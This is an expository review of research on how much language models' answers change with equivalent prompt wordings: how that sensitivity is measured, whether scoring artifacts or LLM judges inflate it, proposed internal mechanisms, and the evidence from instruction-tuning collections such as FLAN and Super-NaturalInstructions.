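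Sadrieh tested four small models (two from the Llama family and two from Qwen), tuned in various ways, on 11 datasets of held-out tasks. On average, the ordinary spread missed 54 percent of the variation on individual questions. The fraction missed averaged over 70 percent on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, because a few templates did badly on nearly all examples.

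The fraction was lower in the larger Qwen model, at 40.5 percent compared with 65.6 percent in the smaller one. In the Llama family it fell only slightly, from 56.8 to 53.4 percent (the text of the thesis gives the second figure as 50). If these results hold more widely, finding one good template will often not help much, since wording that helps with one question may hurt with another. Sadrieh uses this to argue for changing how models are trained.

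The interaction fraction is a share, so a high value does not mean that many answers changed. A model that changes its answer to only two questions in a thousand, in opposite directions, could have a fraction of 1 and still be very reliable. If no answer changes, the fraction is undefined. Random noise raises the fraction, because random changes on individual questions tend to cancel out in the total. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, which removes most of that noise.

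Sadrieh measures the amount of sensitivity with local variance, which is the variance of a question's scores across the wordings, averaged over all questions. In the example, questions 1 to 3 each have a variance of 2/9 and question 4 has none, so the local variance is about 0.17. This measure makes weak models look less sensitive to wording than they are. Adding four questions that the model always got wrong would halve the local variance, even though its scores on the original four would vary just as much. Sadrieh therefore also reports conditional local variance, which counts only questions that the model gets right in at least one wording.

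### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, looked for the lowest quality that a user might get. They took open-ended requests from a small version of AlpacaEval, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then acted as the judge and estimated the probability that a model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own, so a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The results for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, rounded to one decimal place, were:

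| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Best wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5 | 13.3 | 43.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0 | 16.3 | 52.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 11.8 | 36.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 19.1 | 62.4 | 8.7 |

The gap between best and worst for Llama-2-70B-chat is 45.48 points. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst of the eleven wordings for each request separately and then averaged, so the gap is what Sadrieh calls a local span. It does not measure the difference between a good and a bad way of phrasing requests in general. In the example with four questions, their method would give a best score of 100, a worst score of 25 and a gap of 75 points, although the ordinary spread is zero. The reliability score of Dong and colleagues, which also works question by question,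 would be 25 percent.

No single style of wording would therefore push the 70-billion-parameter model down to 9.38. That would take knowing the worst wording of every request, and a user without that knowledge would get about 29. The gap of 45.48 also depends on the number of wordings. Eleven random draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, and the gap is 2.9 times this model's standard deviation of 15.61. It therefore adds little to what the standard deviation already shows, and it would have been much smaller with three paraphrases instead of ten.

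Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust, because the standard deviation does not fall with size. This may underrate the larger models' robustness. A model that loses nearly every comparison has little room to vary, so the small models could look steady partly because they consistently perform poorly.

Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wordings would fail. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on only 2 percent of requests, and there was almost no overlap across all seven models, which suggests that the bad wordings were not simply confusing in themselves. Cao and colleagues also could not identify them from the probability a model assigned to the prompt or from its internal representation of the prompt. This fits Sadrieh's finding that failures usually come from a particular combination of wording and question.

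### Measures that need no right answers

Everything so far requires someone, or some model, to mark the answers. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, wanted a measure for software developers, who often have plenty of inputs but no answer key. Their sensitivity score applies to classification, where a model sorts each input $x$ into one of $C$ classes. The developer runs the input with $Q$ rephrasings $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_Q$ of the instruction and averages the predictions:

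$$\bar{p}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}p(y\mid x,\rho_i)$$

The sensitivity is the entropy of this average, which measures how evenly it is divided among the classes, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}\bar{p}(y\mid x)\ln\bar{p}(y\mid x)$$

If all rephrasings lead to the same class, $S$ is 0. If they divide evenly among all the classes, it is 1. Suppose the four questions in the example had yes-or-no answers. Questions 1 to 3 each get two answers of one kind and one of the other, so each has a sensitivity of 0.92. Question 4 has a sensitivity of 0, and the average over all four is 0.69. Unlike the spread, this score clearly shows that the answers change with the wording.

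Errica and colleagues used 30 rephrasings and set the temperature to zero, so each run gave essentially one definite answer. If they had put the model's probabilities into the formula instead, a model that gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each under every rephrasing would have a sensitivity of 1, even though the wording had no effect.

The sensitivity score does not measure accuracy. When Llama-3-70B sorted scientific texts into seven fields with a simple prompt, its sensitivity was only 0.043, but its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.627. It often made the same mistake however Errica and colleagues phrased the instruction. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, adding a solved example of each class reduced the model's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its F1 from 0.569 to 0.818.

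Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with a score they call consistency. The word usually refers to how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of one request, but their score compares two different inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that belong to the same class:

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\bar{p}(c\mid x)-\bar{p}(c\mid x')\right|$$

This score does need the right answers, since the developer must know which inputs share a class. Errica and colleagues suggest that if it is high while sensitivity is above zero, the rephrasings cause similar mistakes on all inputs of the class, and the developer should work on the prompt. That inference is unsafe because the score compares answers averaged over the wordings. Suppose the right answer to all four questions in the example is "yes". Questions 1 and 2 each get "yes" from two wordings out of three, so their averages are identical and their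 consistency is 1, the maximum. Yet question 1 fails in wording C and question 2 in wording B. Only wording A gets both right, and it gets question 3 wrong, so switching to any one of the three wordings would still leave a mistake.

*POSIX* (Chatterjee and Bhatia, 2024) measures sensitivity using the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Its index takes a response to one prompt, replaces the prompt with an equivalent one, and measures the relative change in the response's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. This detects shifts too small to change the answer. If a new wording cuts the probability of "positive" from 95 to 55 percent, the model still answers "positive" under greedy decoding and its accuracy stays the same, but the index reflects the drop.

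The index can also register changes that don't matter to users. If a new prompt makes the model favour a synonym, a response becomes less likely even though the meaning is the same. Computing the index requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services limit.

Chatterjee and Bhatia compared several open models and found that neither a larger model nor instruction tuning reliably lowered the sensitivity index, but adding even one solved example to the prompt almost always did. Changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice tasks, and paraphrasing had the largest effect on open-ended ones. Studies that vary only the layout, or only the words, may therefore disagree just because they used different kinds of task.

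### Is the problem in the model or in the scoring?

Some of the largest effects look suspicious. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer, and it scored 4 percent. When they put quotation marks around the words, it scored 70 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the first score was probably so low because many of the model's answers were in a form that the marking script did not accept.

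Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models, four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. The templates varied the instruction's wording, the way the prompt asked for a response, and the labels of the answer options. The researchers scored each result in two ways. The first was the usual method, which was likelihood scoring for multiple-choice tests and text matching for others. For the second, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

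The difference was large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ran from 25 to 90 percent across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The low end is what random guessing gives with four options. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The text gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

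Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and negative when they tend to reverse it. They also had people mark the responses of one model to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all twelve templates. The last column gives the share of questions for which the human verdict was the same every time:

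| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Same human verdict in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

In each row, both correlation columns cover the same models. Hua and colleagues also report higher figures for the judge on the three multiple-choice tests, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these include the three commercial models, for which likelihood scoring was not available. Adding stronger models makes a ranking easier, so those figures exaggerate the judge's benefit.

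Results on the MATH benchmark show that careful scoring rules can work as well as a judge. The benchmark's usual scoring simplifies mathematical expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and its rankings were stable without a judge. Stability depended on whether the scoring accepted a correct answer in an unexpected form.

The objection therefore holds for likelihood scoring and crude matching on questions with a definite answer, and it affects how to read older work. Even likelihood scoring, which needs no written answer, can go wrong when a new template relabels the options and the model assigns less probability to the exact continuation that the evaluator scores.

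The human verdicts, however, also varied with the template. Across the six benchmarks, they were the same in all twelve templates for 73 percent of questions, which Hua and colleagues see as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the other 27 percent, and for 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a model gave a right answer in some templates and a wrong one in others. Rigid matching cannot explain this variation, because people read the responses, and greedy decoding leaves little room for chance.

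A model's average score can stay nearly constant while its individual answers change, as the example with four questions shows. Hua and colleagues measured sensitivity by the standard deviation of whole-test scores and by model rankings, neither of which can detect changes that cancel out. They showed that a model's benchmark results need not depend much on the template if the scoring is good, but not that its answer to a single question will stay the same when the wording changes.

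Sadrieh criticises likelihood scoring for the opposite reason, that it can hide sensitivity. The score stays the same as long as the correct option ranks above the others, even if a new wording would make the model begin its written answer differently, change the answer's form or ignore the instruction.

Likelihood scoring can plausibly exaggerate sensitivity when a template changes the probabilities of the listed options but not the written answer, and understate it when a template changes the written answer but not the probabilities. Sadrieh's figures do not show which error is more common, because his main score, ROUGE-L, is also a form of text matching. It measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. A correct answer in unexpected words scores lower, so some of the 54 percent may reflect changes in phrasing rather than correctness.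 The human verdicts that Hua and colleagues collected are better evidence on that point, though they cover only 300 questions and two models.

### Model judges have prompts too

If a model judge is used as the remedy, its own sensitivity to wording matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items from datasets with human labels. The items covered four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each item came with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

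Judges can also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed. To separate this noise from the effect of wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each instruction twice and computed

$$\Delta\text{JSS}=\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}-\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

The first term is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and the second is the share on which it does so when the same prompt is repeated. When judging coherence, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on 99.8 percent of repeated prompts and 79.2 percent of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points.

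The average losses, in points, were:

| Task | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Truth of a statement | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set two points as the smallest loss that mattered. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, they could be confident of a loss above two points only for coherence and truth. Much of the large loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points.

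These results deserve some caution. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark because of serious faults, including a layout that always put the correct candidate first. The new version corrects these faults, but no independent group has confirmed that the paired instructions require the same judgement. None of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two language models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. A temperature of zero reduced this to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also tried a second, equivalent prompt on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

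Some of the five changes may be chance reversals of near ties, because there were only twenty cases and the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, and both judges favoured the first answer on many questions, so part of the 13.6 percent could come from order.

Neither study undermines Hua and colleagues' main result. They gave their judge the correct answer, so it only had to recognise a match, which is much easier than rating coherence or choosing between two good answers. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge. They also used the same judge prompt for all twelve templates, so a different prompt might have shifted all twelve scores but would have had less effect on the differences between them.

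The findings are a bigger problem for open-ended requests, where the judge has no correct answer to check against. Cao and colleagues used such a judge and took the best and worst of eleven verdicts for every request. If the judge's estimates vary by chance, the best and worst verdicts will differ even when all eleven answers are equally good, so some unknown part of the 45.48-point gap may come from the judge. Running each identical prompt several times, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their judges, would give a baseline to subtract. This could take many runs, since Yagubyan found that it took 11 repeated verdicts on average for the majority to match the 50-run result with 95 percent probability.

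## Why equivalent wordings produce different answers

A reworded prompt gives a model different tokens, so its probabilities almost always change a little. It is less obvious why the change is sometimes big enough to alter the answer. Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly from correlations. In a few experiments, they have changed the proposed cause directly to see whether the answers change too.

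### The margin between two answers

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and gives A the probability $p$. The log-odds of A, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measure its lead over B. They are zero when the two are tied and positive when A is ahead. Now suppose a paraphrase shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards B:

| Log-odds of A before | Probability of A | Log-odds after | Probability of A | Answer under greedy decoding |
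|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.3 | 43% | Changes to B |
| 3.0 | 95% | 2.5 | 92% | Stays A |

The same shift flips the answer in the first row and makes almost no difference in the second. With sampling, the chance of drawing A falls by 12 points in the first row and 3 in the second.

If paraphrases shift the log-odds by similar amounts on all questions, answers will change most often where the model is least certain. This could explain why a model's average score stays the same while its individual answers change, because a new wording may push the model towards the right answer on some close questions and away from it on others. A stronger model with wider margins would also change fewer answers, even if its probabilities shifted just as much. But this reasoning doesn't explain what determines the size of the shift.

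### Treating the model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the size of the shift with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. They apply it to the hidden state, which is the model's internal representation of the prompt at a given layer. The function they expand is the log probability of a particular next token $y$, usually the correct answer, given the hidden state $h$. For two equivalent prompts with hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$,

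$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, and the gradient $\nabla_h\log\pi$ lists how fast the log probability changes with each number in $h$. Multiplying each of these slopes by the corresponding difference between the hidden states, and adding up the results, gives the approximate change. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the product of the two vectors' lengths:

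$$\left|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)\right|\le\left\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability, but a large value doesn't necessarily mean the probabilities differ. For example, with a gradient of (2, 0) and a hidden-state difference of (0, 5), the bound is 10 but the approximate change is zero, because the hidden state has moved in a direction that doesn't affect this token.

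Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. By contrast, an image classifier they trained drew pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart and so have to learn each wording separately. (Training on one wording can even work against another.)

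The contrast with the image classifier is unreliable. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two prompts can grow even if the angle between them stays the same. The bound also relies on a straight-line approximation, which is reliable only for small differences, so it may not hold at large distances.

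Within each model family, the bound tended to be higher for models with a higher PromptSensiScore. This existing measure is the share of template pairs in which the model gets a question right with one template and wrong with the other, averaged over questions. Each family had only two or three models, so the correlation is weak evidence.

Liu and Chu also tried to show that the distance between hidden states causes the difference in answers. They ran one prompt through the model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the correct answer's log probability differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49. The gap fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. But copying one prompt's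 state into the other makes the rest of the computation more alike, so the outputs would converge whatever had caused the gap. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden state carries the difference between the prompts, as expected, but not that distance determines how much the answer changes.

A gap of 2.49 means a twelvefold difference in probability, far more than the shift in the margin example. Part of a gap like this may be unrelated to how the model ranks the options. Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a likely next token, while others end with the text of the last option, which makes a letter unlikely. The template can therefore lower the probabilities of all the letters together without changing their order. Consistent with this, Liu and Chu found that the log probabilities of correct and incorrect options shifted by similar amounts. In nine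 of the eleven models, the choice of template also accounted for more of the variation in raw scores than the question did.

In most tests, typing errors in a prompt moved the hidden state furthest, followed by formatting errors such as stray spaces, and then paraphrases. The paper's main text reports that rearranging a template has more effect than swapping in a synonym, but its appendix reports the opposite for every model.

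### Grouping by form instead of meaning

If a model represents prompts by their form more than their content, it may process two versions of one request as different requests. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, looked for this in small models that play text games. Each prompt gave the player's goal, the possible actions, a description of the scene and an inventory, in one of four formulations: plain lines, the same lines in another order, lines marked with tags, or ordinary prose. After training on one formulation, a model's success rate could drop by more than 30 percent on another.

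One study compared hidden states for game prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Before any training on the games, similarity was above 0.99 for different situations in the same formulation, but only 0.38 to 0.55 for the same situation in different formulations. The prompts' hidden states therefore clustered mainly by formulation.

Aissi and colleagues then compared two remedies. One was to train on all four formulations. The other was to train on a single formulation with an added penalty, called a contrastive loss, that pulls together the hidden states of the same situation in different formulations and pushes apart those of different situations. They tested both on a fifth formulation that neither had used:

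| Model | Training | Similarity across formulations | Success on the new formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | All four formulations | 0.37 | 77% |
| | Contrastive | 0.81 | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | All four formulations | 0.47 | 80% |
| | Contrastive | 0.81 | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | All four formulations | 0.50 | 66% |
| | Contrastive | 0.94 | 76% |

This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed the representations and success improved. But the contrastive loss also raised accuracy from 25 to 52 percent on questions that required counting objects in the game, so the models may have improved because they learned more about the game. And training on all four formulations made success more even across them while leaving the hidden states about as far apart as before, so a model can behave more consistently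 without representing the prompts more alike.

Prompts in the same formulation share layout and order as well as many words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of shared words by using sets of three sentences. In one example, the original is "the cat chased the dog", the paraphrase is "the dog was chased by the cat", and the third sentence, "the dog chased the cat", has the same words as the original but a different meaning. A layer of the model passes the test if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the third sentence.

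Rizwan and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The two versions performed similarly up to about the middle layers, after which the tuned versions improved faster. But even the upper layers of the tuned versions often failed on the harder of two datasets, which changes attributes and relations. The researchers suggest that models learn this reliance on shared words in pretraining, where surface cues often help predict the next token, and that instruction tuning only partly corrects it. They did not test whether the sentences a model confuses internally are also the ones that lead it to inconsistent answers. Sun and colleagues found only a weak link between distance and accuracy in Flan-T5.

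Hidden states that stay far apart can still change in the same way. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) examines how a model's hidden states move when one prompt replaces another. The study fitted a mathematical transformation to the movement produced by a paraphrase of the new prompt, then tested how well it predicted the states under the original wording. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, on a set of emotional stories, this transformation predicted those states nearly as well as one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. Paraphrases therefore had largely the same effect on this model.

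### Familiar language

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, propose that a prompt works better when its language is more familiar to the model. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Gonen and colleagues found that, over a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to perform better, as long as they were reasonable prompts for the task. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token of the prompt as if choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers started with a few hand-written prompts per task and made more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into another language and back.

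This doesn't show that familiarity itself improves the answers, because a low-perplexity prompt may also be clearer or more grammatical, or may resemble text that came before similar answers in pretraining. Cao and colleagues could not identify the worst wording of each request from the prompt's probability. Both findings can hold because perplexity could predict which template does better on average over a task without predicting which wording will fail on a particular question.

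### Average quality and stability

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, claim a general law that prompts with higher average performance are also more stable. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and another model, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eleven scores, and fitted the line

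$$\mu=93.60-1.083\,\sigma$$

The line accounts for 70 percent of the variation in the means. But such a relationship could easily arise without any law of prompting, because where most answers are good, an occasional failure lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. For example, if all eleven answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 30 instead, the mean falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to 17.

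Many of the variants were not equivalent to the original instruction. Only two of the ten were plain paraphrases, while the others changed the tone, added irrelevant background, introduced typing errors or made the request vaguer. The judge compared all eleven answers with the original instruction, so an answer that suited a vaguer request could lose marks. The judge's prompt also included an instruction to give different scores for even subtle differences, which would itself increase the standard deviation.

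Xie and colleagues then looked for sequences of one to three words that were unusually common in the 3,247 instructions with above-median scores and below-median variation. They found technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". But these instructions also differed from the others in what they asked for. "Algorithm" is likely to appear in programming requests, which may get more consistent scores for reasons unrelated to their wording.

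To test whether technical terms and explicit directions make scores more stable, the researchers had a model rewrite prompts to include more of both. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell by 23 to 53 percent in all six types of task. The average score rose in four of them but fell for medical questions and creative writing. This is an intervention, but the rewriting often changed the request. In one example, a prompt for a function to sort a list became a prompt that named QuickSort, a particular sorting method. A more specific request leaves the model fewer ways to answer, but that doesn't explain why two equally specific wordings give different results.

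### Activating the right task

The most direct causal evidence comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026). They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They converted each head's output into words and found that some heads' outputs described the task. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", for example, one head's output translated to "cities". Other heads produced candidate answers, such as "Tokyo".

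Yang and colleagues studied 17 simple tasks, with most of the main results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, 73 percent of the task-describing heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or only solved examples. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. Adding solved examples tended to activate more of them, and more strongly, which may be why examples make models less sensitive to wording.

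The researchers then took prompts that had failed and replaced the output of these heads with a scaled-up average of their output on successful prompts. This corrected some of the wrong answers. It also raised the score of the correct answer in the heads that retrieve answers, as expected if a weak task signal leaves too small a margin. In a separate test, signals from a related task did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come simply from making the heads more active.

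A prompt can also activate a competing task. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", intending it to name each product's maker. North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Such ambiguous examples weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for naming a country.

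These experiments show that strengthening the task signal can make a failed prompt work, but not that a weak signal caused every failure. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task. Most of the tasks can also be described in a single word. It remains unclear why one wording activates the heads more strongly than another.

### Are instructions understood?

A misleading instruction should hurt a model that understands instructions as people do. Webson and Pavlick tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) by writing more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some deliberately irrelevant or misleading, and training several models on a small number of examples. The models often learned just as fast with the bad templates as with the good ones. The words they had to give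 as answers, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

This is strong evidence that the models did not need a sensible instruction to learn the task, but weaker evidence that they cannot understand instructions, because the training examples already showed them what to do. Webson and Pavlick describe the results as mixed for instruction-tuned models that received no examples. Their conclusion also assumes that people would do much better with a helpful instruction than with a misleading one, as *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) points out.

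The instruction can matter a great deal when a model has little else to go on, as Gu and colleagues found when they gave the wrong task definition and no solved examples. A model may therefore use the instruction as one clue among several, with any examples, the form of the input and the permitted answers as the others. That would explain how it can ignore a misleading instruction in one setting but change its answer because of a harmless paraphrase in another.

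## Evidence for training on many tasks and instructions

From 2021 to 2023, researchers tried to make models follow instructions better mainly by training them on more kinds of tasks. Their experiments support training on varied tasks, at least when the test tasks resemble the training tasks. The evidence for collecting millions of examples is weaker. Most of the tests had short, fixed answers, so they are poor evidence of how well models handle open-ended requests.

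### How researchers build the collections

Converting existing datasets with templates, as in FLAN and T0, takes little work because ten templates are enough for a dataset of any size. However, it only covers tasks that already have published data.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, widened the range by inviting other people to contribute tasks. The process had five steps:

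1. Contributors proposed tasks. They took some from published datasets and some from by-products of earlier data collection, such as quality ratings of paraphrased questions. Others they made up, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters.
2. They wrote a definition of each task and a few examples of right and wrong answers, with explanations.
3. An automatic check looked for duplicates and badly unbalanced labels.
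4. One or two other contributors reviewed the task, usually over four to six rounds, until they were happy with the instructions.
5. Crowdworkers reported any remaining faults in the English tasks.

The 88 contributors produced 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about five million examples in total and at most 6,500 per task. Each task has a single definition, averaging 57 words, so adding a task to this collection always adds one wording as well.

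Self-Instruct, a method from late 2022, has a language model write the data. A program prompts the model with a few tasks from a small hand-written pool, and the model writes new instructions, then inputs and answers for them. A filter discards instructions that overlap too much with ones already in the pool, the rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats. The 52,000 Alpaca examples came from a simplified version of this procedure, in which a stronger OpenAI model wrote the answers used to train a smaller Llama model. The number of tasks and the number of wordings increase together here as well, since nearly every example has its own instruction. Nobody checks most of the answers, so the model trained on them also learns their mistakes.

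Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, list the size of each public collection up to 2022, including their own, Flan 2022, which merges several earlier ones:

| Collection | Tasks | Examples | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | Datasets and templates |
| P3, used for T0 | 62 | 12 million | Datasets and templates |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | about 1,600 | 5 million | Contributed tasks |
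| Self-Instruct | unknown | 82,000 | Written by GPT-3 |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | Earlier collections, with new reasoning, dialogue and programming data |

Longpre and colleagues warn that these are estimates because collections count tasks differently. A model may also train on far fewer examples than a collection contains. For example, FLAN was limited to 30,000 examples per dataset, so it trained on at most 1.86 million.

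### Adding tasks, examples or wordings

In an early test, Wei and colleagues held out three groups of tasks and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out groups rose with every group they added except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. But each new group added datasets, examples and wordings as well as a new kind of task, so this result cannot show which of them helped.

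Wei and colleagues came closer to separating them in a further experiment, which kept the seven groups fixed and varied the number of datasets per group and templates per dataset. Going from one dataset per group to four raised performance on the held-out tasks by almost 10 percent on average. Going from one template to ten made almost no difference. This surprised them, since they had written ten templates to stop the model from fitting too closely to any one wording. They suggest that such a large model may not easily overfit in this way. Sanh and colleagues, whose T0 models were much smaller, concluded from their own tests that many diverse prompts are important. The templates experiment measured average accuracy, not consistency across wordings.

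Including an instruction mattered much more than the number of versions. Wei and colleagues also trained on the same data with the instructions removed. Across four held-out groups, the average score was 55.2 with normal training, 46.6 when each input included only the names of its task and dataset, and 37.3 with neither instructions nor names. All three models received ordinary instructions in the test, which put the last two at a disadvantage because they had never seen any. However, the model trained on names scored only 47.0 when the test used names too, so unfamiliar prompts explain little of its deficit.

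Wang and colleagues varied tasks and examples separately, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others, none of which came from the same datasets as the training tasks. The model's score for word overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tasks $T$:

$$\text{score}\approx a+b\log_2 T$$

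Here $b$ is the number of points gained each time the number of tasks doubles. Going from 100 to 200 tasks therefore helps about as much as going from 350 to 700. The score keeps rising throughout the range tested, but each extra task adds less than the one before.

When the set of tasks stayed the same, performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 examples across 757 tasks, roughly 1 percent of the full collection. Adding tasks also added examples, but the new tasks probably account for most of the gain, since more examples of old tasks helped so little. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support training on many tasks and give some reason to doubt that millions of examples are needed. Because each new task also brought new wording, the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

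### The number of tasks and the size of the model

Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) introduced the Flan 2022 collection of tasks in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* and used it to tune models as large as Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of model size, Longpre and colleagues tuned each of five sizes of T5 on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks from this collection, and on the whole collection.

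On eight tasks that were in every training set, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though the larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full collection was used. Adding tasks therefore leaves less of a model's capacity for each one, but this outweighed the benefit for new tasks only in the smallest model.

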